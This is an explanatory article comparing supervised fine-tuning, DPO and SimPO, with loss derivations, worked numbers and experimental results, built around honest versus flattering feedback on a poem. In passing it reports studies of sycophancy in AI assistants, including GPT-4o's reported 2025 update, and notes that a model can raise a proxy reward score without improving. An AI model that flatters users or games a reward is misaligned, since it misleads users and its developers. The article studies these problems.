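# Direct preference optimisation and SimPO compared with supervised fine-tuning for teaching language models subtle behavioural distinctions

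## What is being taught, and how can one tell whether a model has learned it?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both change how a language model behaves after its initial training on a large body of text. SFT raises the probability of given example responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO, a later variant, does not use the frozen copy. Developers often run SFT first and a preference method afterwards. An experiment can therefore test whether DPO works better than SFT or whether it adds anything after SFT, but answering one question does not answer the other.

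### Tokens and response probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the response y, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, define it in this way:

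π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. A response of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about two in ten billion, even though no single token was surprising. Numbers this small are awkward to handle, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product of the token probabilities into a sum. Each further token can only lower the total, so long responses tend to have lower probabilities than short ones.

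Training adjusts a model's parameters to make some responses to a prompt more probable. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so others must become less probable. A model has learned not to flatter when flattering responses have become improbable where they would be inappropriate, including on prompts absent from the training data.

### A difference that depends on context

A subtle behavioural distinction is a difference between two fluent, plausible responses where the context decides which is better. For example, a hint helps a pupil who is practising long division, but an engineer who needs the figure wants the answer. A wrong sum, by contrast, is wrong whoever is asking. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day, which give much the same advice in a different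 manner. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run.

Suppose that a user shares an eight-line poem about a dead grandmother and asks, "What do you think?" The poem is weak. It rhymes "love" with "above", and its roses and tears could come from any poem of mourning. It has one fresh detail, the grandmother's reading glasses, still lying folded on a seed catalogue. A model might give any of these replies:

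- The flattering reply: "This is a stunning poem. Every line is full of feeling, and you have a rare gift."
- The glasses reply: "The glasses on the seed catalogue are the best thing here, because they belong to her and nobody else. The roses and tears are more general. I would cut them and give the glasses more room."
- The rhyme reply: "She clearly meant a great deal to you. At the moment the rhymes are choosing some of your words, as with 'above'. Try one verse without rhyme and see what you would say about her."

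All three replies are grammatical and friendly. The flattering one misrepresents the poem. The other two are honest and tactful but share almost no phrases, and neither is a less polished version of the other.

Anthropic asks for this kind of conduct in its published constitution for its Claude models, where it wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It gives the example of an owner whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether anything could have been done. Claude should not necessarily say that nothing could, but it may point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner did not have at the time. Claude can be tactful in choosing what to emphasise, but it should not say anything false.

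Models have had trouble with cases like the poem for some time. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five AI assistants for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, then repeated the requests with a sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really like the poem" added. The feedback frequently became more positive, although the text under review was the same. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively sycophantic after an update in April 2025, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear, even though OpenAI's published specification discourages this.

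Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the quality of the user's contribution and subtracts the quality one would expect from that person. The larger the difference, the more praise the contribution warrants. Excess praise is the praise given minus the praise warranted, with a floor of zero. Warm congratulations for solving a simple sum therefore count as fitting for a five-year-old and excessive for an engineer. Human annotators who applied the distinction to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found excessive praise in 49.6% of its responses on moral reasoning and in none of those on economics questions with a definite answer. Adding "What do you think?" to otherwise identical messages raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2%, by the paper's automatic measure. A poem sent with that question is thus close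 to the worst case, because poems have no definite right answer and the question invites reassurance.

### Gold responses and preference pairs

SFT data pair each prompt with a gold response, the one the model is trained to imitate. For the poem, a developer might choose the glasses reply, and training then makes that reply more probable, token by token. The flattering reply and the rhyme reply are both absent from the data, which don't indicate that one was left out deliberately and the other by accident.

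A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with the better response labelled "chosen" and the worse "rejected". Here the developer could make one pair in which the glasses reply is chosen over the flattering reply, and a second in which the rhyme reply is chosen over the same flattering reply. A pair made of the two honest replies would be harder to label, since two good editors might well disagree about which is better.

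Preference pairs can be easier to obtain than exemplary answers because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, people can often judge which of two responses is better more easily than experts can write a good one. Someone who could not have written the glasses reply may still see at once that it is better than the flattering one.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, built both SFT and DPO data from the same multiple-choice questions about implied meaning and social situations. For SFT, they used the correct option as the gold response. For DPO, they used it as the chosen response and the other options as rejected ones, which they considered less apt rather than simply wrong. They then trained the same chat models, which had already been through general instruction training, with either SFT or DPO. Both methods used the same prompts and good answers,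 but only DPO had the weaker answers to learn from, so such an experiment compares two amounts of information as well as two training objectives.

Before DPO, the usual way to learn from preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov and colleagues divide into three phases. First, developers apply SFT to a model with high-quality examples. Next, they use this model to produce pairs of answers, ask people to mark the better answer in each pair, and train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons in which the probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more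 probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the model from the first phase. Lambert warns that the score is at best a proxy for what people want, so a model can raise it without getting better. DPO and SimPO also learn from preference pairs, but they use neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

### Judging the responses

Multiple choice is the easiest test to mark, but it can mislead. Wu and colleagues show a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters that picked the right explanation of why a speaker had suddenly changed the subject, but missed the point when it had to explain the scene in its own words. When a user shares a poem, the model also has to write its own response, and someone has to judge how good that response is.

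Having people rank responses is the most direct way to tell whether a model has learned a distinction. Wu and colleagues asked 12 volunteers to rank four responses to the same question, shown in random order: the gold response and those of the original model, the SFT model and the DPO model. They used 192 questions in all. The best response received 4 points and the worst 1, so the average across the four sources is always 2.5. A source's score shows only how its responses compared with the other three, not whether any of them were good.

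People also disagree about subtle cases. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave two experienced American schoolteachers a definition of praise and asked them to mark responses in which it was excessive. Their agreement was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A more awkward problem is that people like flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written response that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* quotes a 2026 study in *Science* whose participants rated sycophantic responses as more trustworthy. The grandmother's grandchild may prefer the flattering reply, while an editor would probably rank it last. Before accepting a human score as evidence of tact, one needs to know who gave it and what they were asked to judge.

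Human rating is slow and expensive, so most experiments use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares responses. They usually summarise the results as a win rate. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, the evaluated model and a fixed baseline model both respond to 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 compares each pair of responses and estimates the probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

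Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length changes the win rate. They took the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, and changed only the instruction about style. It won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's responses if both responses in each pair were equally long. It uses a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the identity of the model, the difference in length between the two responses, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero in the regression then gives the corrected win rate. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer together than before. The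 correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of models, which is based on people's votes on anonymous pairs of responses, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Correcting for length matters a good deal for DPO. On the leaderboard of March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO had a plain win rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for a GPT-4 version from June 2023. The DPO model's answers were more than twice as long, and each was chosen as the best of sixteen attempts. After length control, the DPO model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

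Length control has its own drawback because it assumes, as Dubois and colleagues acknowledge, that replies should be compared at equal length. The glasses reply is longer than the flattering reply because it gives reasons, and those reasons make it useful. A judge that favours long answers would correctly choose the glasses reply, but because of its length, and might switch to the flattering reply if someone padded it to three paragraphs.

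Judge models differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other with no new facts. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges chose an answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over the same content in plain prose in 73% to 97% of cases, while two human annotators did so in 57%. The human figure comes from only 30 pairs, but the gap is wide. A model that learned to use bullet points during fine-tuning could therefore score higher with such a judge without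 becoming more tactful, and controlling for length would not remove the gain.

Even a judge without such habits may be poor at the distinction itself. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the whole conversation, including information about who the user was, and asked it to judge sycophancy. They measured how often a randomly picked excessive response received a higher score than a randomly picked acceptable one, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.4 reached 0.700. Their own measure, which scores praise sentence by sentence and subtracts what the context warrants, reached 0.919. They had fitted that measure to their own annotations, which raises its score somewhat, but on the schoolteachers' independent labels it still reached 0.843, compared with 0.699 for GPT-5.4.

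## How do supervised fine-tuning and DPO change a model?

SFT and DPO both train a model by gradient descent. A loss function turns the model's probabilities for the training responses into a single number, which is lower when those probabilities are closer to what the developer wants. The gradient of the loss measures how a small change in each parameter would affect that number. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The two methods use different losses, so their steps raise and lower different probabilities.

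### The SFT loss

The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the gold response. It splits into one term per token, as in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026):

L_SFT = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

For a gold response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the terms are 0.693, 0.916 and 0.105, and the loss is 1.71. The least probable token contributes most. The gradient of the loss is the sum of the terms' gradients, so a training step raises the probability of the gold tokens, each given the gold tokens before it.

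No other response appears in this formula, so other responses lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose a model can answer the grandmother poem in just three ways: the flattering reply, with probability 60%, and the glasses reply and the rhyme reply, with 20% each. The model holds one adjustable score per reply and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If the glasses reply is the gold response, the SFT gradient raises its score by one minus its probability, which is 0.8, and lowers every other score by that reply's own probability. The flattering reply's score falls by 0.6 and the rhyme reply's by 0.2. The flattering reply's score falls further only because that reply was more probable. If the rhyme reply had started at 60%, SFT would have lowered its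 score by 0.6 too, even though that reply is honest.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training steps affect a model's predictions, describes SFT as teaching a model "what to do", while many preference methods also teach it "what not to do". Teaching a model what not to do requires a loss that includes the rejected response.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues obtained such a loss by starting from the objective of RLHF and eliminating the reward model algebraically.

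The derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model of choice. Let r(x, y) be the reward of response y to prompt x, and write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The probability that a person prefers y⁺ is

p(y⁺ over y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to the reward of every possible reply to the poem would leave all the predicted choices as they were.

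The next ingredient is the objective of the reinforcement learning phase, which balances reward against distance from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over responses that the model itself produces. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model puts probability on responses that were improbable under the reference model. β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and because without it the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

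This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into minimising the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β. Now define a new distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, the best model is π*. This is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β.

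In the three-reply example, suppose each honest reply has a reward of 1 and the flattering one has a reward of 0. With β = 1, the optimum gives the flattering reply a probability of 36%, down from 60%. With β = 0.5 the probability is 17%, and with β = 0.1 it is less than 0.01%. The two honest replies split the rest equally in each case because they have equal rewards and started with equal probabilities.

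With three replies, Z(x) is easy to compute. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of a hundred tokens, so nobody can add them all up. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by rearranging the formula to give the reward in terms of the optimal model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

They then substitute this expression for both rewards in the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for each and disappears from the difference. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains only the optimal model and the reference model. Putting the model in training, π, in place of the optimal one, and choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss for a pair:

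L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The quantity β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive if the response is more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. The expression inside σ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss is −log σ(margin).

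Rafailov and colleagues prove that replacing a separate reward with this expression does not limit which preferences the model can represent, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Rewards that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal model, and every such family contains exactly one reward of the form β log (π/π_ref).

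For each pair, DPO computes the log-probabilities of both responses under the model being trained and under the frozen reference. The model generates no new text during training. The reference is normally the SFT model that produced the response pairs. Where Rafailov and colleagues had no such model, they made one by applying SFT to the chosen responses. Their standard procedure therefore runs DPO after SFT.

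### The poem as a worked example

For the pair in which the glasses reply is chosen and the flattering reply is rejected, suppose that β = 0.1 and that the reference model gives the glasses reply a log-probability of −60 and the flattering reply −25. Much of that gap comes from length, since the glasses reply has more than twice as many words.

Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero. The margin is then also zero, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 for every pair. The table shows this starting point and two possible later states.

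| State of the model | Glasses reply (chosen) | Flattering reply (rejected) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −60 | −25 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up 1, rejected down 2 | −59 | −27 | 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Chosen down 1, rejected down 4 | −61 | −29 | 0.1 × (−1 + 4) = 0.3 | 0.554 |

In the second row, the glasses reply is 2.7 times as probable as before, and the flattering reply is 7.4 times less probable. In the third, the glasses reply is 2.7 times less probable than before. The loss is the same because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. *From r to Q* (2024) and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) report that both probabilities sometimes fall in real training while the margin grows.

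### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The bracket contains two SFT gradients with opposite signs, so a step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is a weight between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 once the margin has reached 0.3. The weight is 0.95 for a pair with a margin of −3, where the implicit rewards are in the wrong order, and 0.05 for a pair with a margin of +3. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that are still in the wrong order.

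The three-reply model shows how DPO differs from SFT. DPO subtracts the SFT gradient for the flattering reply from the SFT gradient for the glasses reply, and the terms that arise because the probabilities sum to one cancel exactly. Apart from the weight and β, which only scale the step, DPO raises the glasses reply's score by 1, lowers the flattering reply's score by 1, and leaves the rhyme reply's score unchanged.

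| Reply | Start | After one SFT step | After one DPO step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses (gold or chosen) | 20.0% | 47.4% | 56.4% |
| Flattering (absent from SFT data, rejected in DPO) | 60.0% | 35.1% | 22.9% |
| Rhyme (absent from both) | 20.0% | 17.5% | 20.7% |

Of the two steps, only the SFT step makes the second honest reply less probable. In a real language model, replies share parameters instead of having separate scores, so training on one reply also changes the probability of similar ones, including replies that appear in no pair. The table shows only the direct effect of each loss, and these indirect effects have to be measured by experiment.

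The weight is necessary. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without the DPO weight. On a summarisation task, the resulting model wrote "when" dozens of times in a row instead of a summary. A log-probability can keep falling without limit as the probability approaches zero, and DPO's shrinking weight slows that fall.

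### Improvement relative to the reference model

The implicit reward measures change relative to the reference model, so a pair can have a positive margin while the rejected response is still more probable. In the second row of the worked example, the flattering reply started 35 ahead in log-probability and is still 32 ahead, yet the loss and the weight have both fallen. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1 and the chosen response starts 3 behind. After some training it is 1 behind, which gives a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.119, so the pair has lost most of its influence while the rejected response is still more probable.

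Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues checked UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preference pairs with AI-generated labels, using three reference models based on Llama 3 8B. Even the strongest, which had already been through preference training, gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Their remedy treats the reference model as neutral on those pairs, which keeps the weight high until the chosen response overtakes the rejected one. On general instruction-following tests, it improved on DPO's results by an average of 41.2% in relative terms, which suggests that the fading weight makes DPO less effective in practice.

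In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the optimal model π* makes the chosen response more probable than the rejected one in every pair. In log-probabilities, the chosen response's lead under π* is its lead under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by β, so the condition fails if the rejected response is far enough ahead under the reference model. For the poem, the lead starts at −35. With β = 0.1, the glasses reply becomes more probable than the flattering one only if its reward is more than 3.5 higher, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that more than 97% of people would choose it. If 90% would, the flattering reply is still 13 ahead under π*.

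The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that DPO and RLHF have different objectives. The substitution in the DPO derivation holds whichever response π* makes more probable, and Yang and colleagues note that RLHF would also leave the rejected response more probable, as the best trade-off between reward and penalty. The problem comes from the shared objective, because its penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves that model's bad habits along with its good ones.

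A higher probability for one flattering reply does not prove that a model usually flatters. An honest response to the poem can take thousands of forms, and although each is improbable, their combined probability may exceed that of a handful of stock compliments. Total log-probability also penalises longer responses, which is one reason SimPO uses the average log-probability per token and drops the reference model.

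### Choosing β

With a larger β, the same change in the probabilities gives a larger margin, so training on a pair slows sooner. In the worked example, where β = 0.1, a rise of 1 and a fall of 2 gave a margin of 0.3 and a weight of 0.43. With β = 0.5, the same changes give a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 0.18, so training on that pair has already slowed. With β = 0.01, the margin is 0.03 and the weight is 0.49, close to its starting value of 0.5. To match a preference that 90% of people share, the margin must reach 2.2. The two log-probabilities must then move apart by 4.4 with β = 0.5, by 22 with β = 0.1 and by 220 with β = 0.01.

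Most datasets contain only one label for each pair, which weakens the restraint. If the glasses reply is always preferred to the flattering one, the loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. How far the model moves then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much β and the learning rate matter. The study applied SFT to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then applied DPO with many combinations of the two settings. It rated the results on the Elo scale, where a difference in rating corresponds to a probability of winning a comparison. For the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO added 176 points to the SFT model's rating, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons against it. The best and worst DPO settings were about 295 points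 apart, and the worst lowered the model's rating below that of the SFT model.

No setting worked everywhere. On the first preference dataset, β = 0.01, the lowest value tested, gave the best overall results at every model size. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to UltraFeedback and kept the same SFT models, the combination of settings that had been best on the first dataset was the worst of the nine they compared for the two largest models. The DPO loss on held-out pairs was also a poor basis for choosing a setting. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest held-out loss had the worst chat performance. Each setting was run only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but an experiment that tries a single β and finds DPO no better than SFT provides little evidence about DPO in general.

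### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with little tuning. They mainly compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was then the usual algorithm for RLHF.

In the first task, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the true reward was known. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward for any given distance from the reference model, beating even a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly.

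The second task was to summarise Reddit posts. Every method started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones in about 61% of cases, compared with 57% for PPO at its best. Rafailov and colleagues also gave the SFT model a second round of SFT on the chosen summaries, which did not improve it significantly. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, DPO also learned from the rejected responses, while SFT did not. In a separate test with human judges, DPO's summaries won 58% of comparisons with PPO's, while the original SFT model's summaries won 43% of comparisons with PPO's.

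No SFT model existed for the third task, single-turn dialogue, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen responses and then ran DPO. Among the computationally efficient methods, only DPO produced responses that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the dataset. All three tasks therefore tested what DPO adds after SFT, not whether it can replace SFT.

### SFT as a form of reward learning

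Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT and DPO are more alike than their losses suggest. They start from the general problem of imitation, which is to make the model's responses resemble an expert's, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. They show that this is equivalent to searching for a reward while keeping the model optimal for the current reward. Finding the optimal model for a given reward under a KL penalty has an exact solution, which DPO uses, so they can express the reward through the model's own probabilities, as DPO does.

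The result depends on how the distance between the model and the expert is measured. With total variation, the objective becomes the log-probability of the gold response minus its log-probability under the reference model, plus terms treated as constant. The reference model is frozen, so its term has no gradient, and the objective has the same gradient as ordinary SFT. On this view, SFT on the glasses reply raises that reply's implicit reward, while DPO raises it relative to the implicit reward of the flattering reply.

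The equivalence is weaker than it sounds, because the formula that Wang and colleagues use for total variation holds only for rewards within a narrow range. They later drop that restriction, although implicit rewards can grow without limit. Their practical point is that nothing in the SFT gradient keeps the model near its starting point, and this still holds because it follows directly from the SFT loss. They propose compensating with a smaller learning rate during SFT.

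To test this, they trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then with DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback. They cut the SFT learning rate from the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral, and left the second-stage settings unchanged. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and training | Usual SFT learning rate | Smaller SFT learning rate |
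|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT then DPO | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT then SimPO | 23.5% | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO | 15.6% | 21.5% |

The change made little difference to the SFT models themselves and a larger one to the models trained from them. It did not always help, and Mistral with SimPO fell from 22.6% to 14.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The models with the usual learning rate were public ones trained by other researchers, so the two columns may differ in more than the learning rate. A smaller learning rate could also help for reasons unrelated to the missing penalty, such as less overfitting to the SFT data.

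In a second experiment, which gives more direct evidence about the penalty, Wang and colleagues replaced total variation with other distance measures, which give SFT losses that keep a restraining term. With one of these losses, based on the Pearson χ² divergence, Mistral scored slightly lower after SFT (6.2% instead of 6.7%) but higher after DPO (23.1% instead of 21.5%). Llama showed the same pattern. The SFT model with the best score may therefore not be the best starting point for DPO.

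Heavier SFT sometimes prepares a model better for DPO. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to detect security vulnerabilities in code and found that more passes through the SFT data led to better results after DPO. The number of passes is a different setting from the learning rate, and the task is different too. Whether code is vulnerable has a definite answer, and the model may need a good deal of SFT before it can tell vulnerable code from its repaired version.

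The order of the two stages also matters. Wang and colleagues split their SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated between them. The length-controlled win rate rose to 8.1%, 11.9% and 13.3% after the first three rounds of DPO, but fell to 4.6%, 4.8% and 5.1% after the rounds of SFT that followed them. The fourth round of DPO did not bring it back up.

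## What does SimPO do differently from DPO?

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, trains on the same preference pairs as DPO but scores the responses differently. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) dropped the reference model from the DPO loss, replaced a response's total log-probability with its average per token, and added a target margin γ (gamma), the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's.

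### The SimPO loss

With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the loss for a pair is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

SimPO defines the implicit reward of a response as β times its average log-probability per token. With the margin defined as before, the loss is −log σ(margin − γ).

Suppose that β = 2 and γ = 1, the values that Meng and colleagues used for one of their Llama 3 models and that *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also uses. Suppose also that the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected one −1.1, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 45% and 33%. The implicit rewards are −1.6 and −2.2, so the margin is 0.6. Subtracting γ leaves −0.4, and the loss is −log σ(−0.4) = 0.913. With γ = 0 it would be 0.437. The loss is high because the margin is smaller than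 γ, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly.

The table compares this pair with three others. The weight, as in DPO, is the factor that scales the training step for a pair.

| Average log-probability, chosen and rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 and −1.25 | −0.5 | 1.701 | 0.82 |
| −0.8 and −1.1 | 0.6 | 0.913 | 0.60 |
| −0.8 and −1.3 | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
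| −0.8 and −1.8 | 2.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

The margin equals γ when the two averages differ by γ/β, which is 0.5 here. A typical token of the chosen response is then 1.65 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens past this point, but the weight shrinks.

DPO also has a target margin, though a less obvious one. Meng and colleagues point out that the reference model's part of the DPO loss, which is β times the chosen response's lead under that model, acts as γ but varies from pair to pair. In the poem example, the glasses reply starts 35 behind the flattering reply, so with β = 0.1 the DPO target is −3.5. SimPO sets the same positive target for every pair, which avoids the problem Yuan and colleagues found in DPO, that it meets its target too early.

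The gradient for one pair is

∇L_SimPO = −β × σ(γ − margin) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺| − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)/|y⁻|]

If the glasses reply has 40 tokens and the flattering reply has 20, each token of the flattering reply has twice as much weight in the SimPO gradient as each token of the glasses reply. DPO weights all tokens equally, so long responses influence training more than short ones.

SimPO gives every token in a response the same weight, which may not suit a distinction that depends on a few words. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the gradient comes from a small share of tokens, mainly those to which the model assigns a low probability. It applied the SimPO loss only to tokens with a below-average probability for their response, which improved results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

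### The mismatch between training and generation

Meng and colleagues' main argument against DPO is that the implicit reward it trains is not the quantity that guides generation, because the reference model plays no part in writing a response after training.

In the poem example, the flattering reply has a higher log-probability than the glasses reply, both in total and per token. Its average per token starts at −1.25, against −1.5 for the glasses reply. When the DPO margin reaches +0.3, the averages are −1.35 and −1.475, so the flattering reply still has the higher average. Meng and colleagues found that the rejected reply also had the higher average in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly. This can't happen with SimPO, because its implicit reward is the average log-probability multiplied by β.

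The argument supports dropping the reference model more strongly than it supports averaging log-probability over a response's length. Beam search, which generates text by keeping and comparing several partial responses, does rank candidates by average log-probability. But in ordinary sampling, the chance of producing a response is its total probability, which is not divided by length. Meng and colleagues used sampling for AlpacaEval 2, and for Arena-Hard they always took the most probable next token.

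A better reason for averaging is that responses differ in length. Without a reference model, a loss based on total log-probability would start with the glasses reply 35 behind, largely because it is longer. Training would then have to raise the probability of long responses to an unnatural degree. DPO avoids much of this problem by subtracting the reference model's log-probability, which is also lower for longer responses.

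### The original experiments

Meng and colleagues ran every preference method after SFT or on a model that was already a capable chat assistant. Their results therefore show what SimPO adds to SFT and how it compares with DPO when used this way, but not whether it could replace SFT.

*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* tests the method on Base and Instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The Base versions were trained with SFT on UltraChat and then on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. The Instruct versions started from the developers' own chat models. Each chat model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM, a model that ranks responses, supplied the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. The Instruct training labels therefore came from a reward model, although SimPO's loss doesn't use one.

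The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by plain win rates on Arena-Hard. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for both.

| Starting model | Before preference training | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.4% / 1.3% | 15.1% / 10.4% | 21.5% / 16.6% |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.1% / 12.6% | 26.8% / 16.3% | 32.1% / 21.0% |
| Llama 3 Base | 6.2% / 3.3% | 18.2% / 15.9% | 22.0% / 23.4% |
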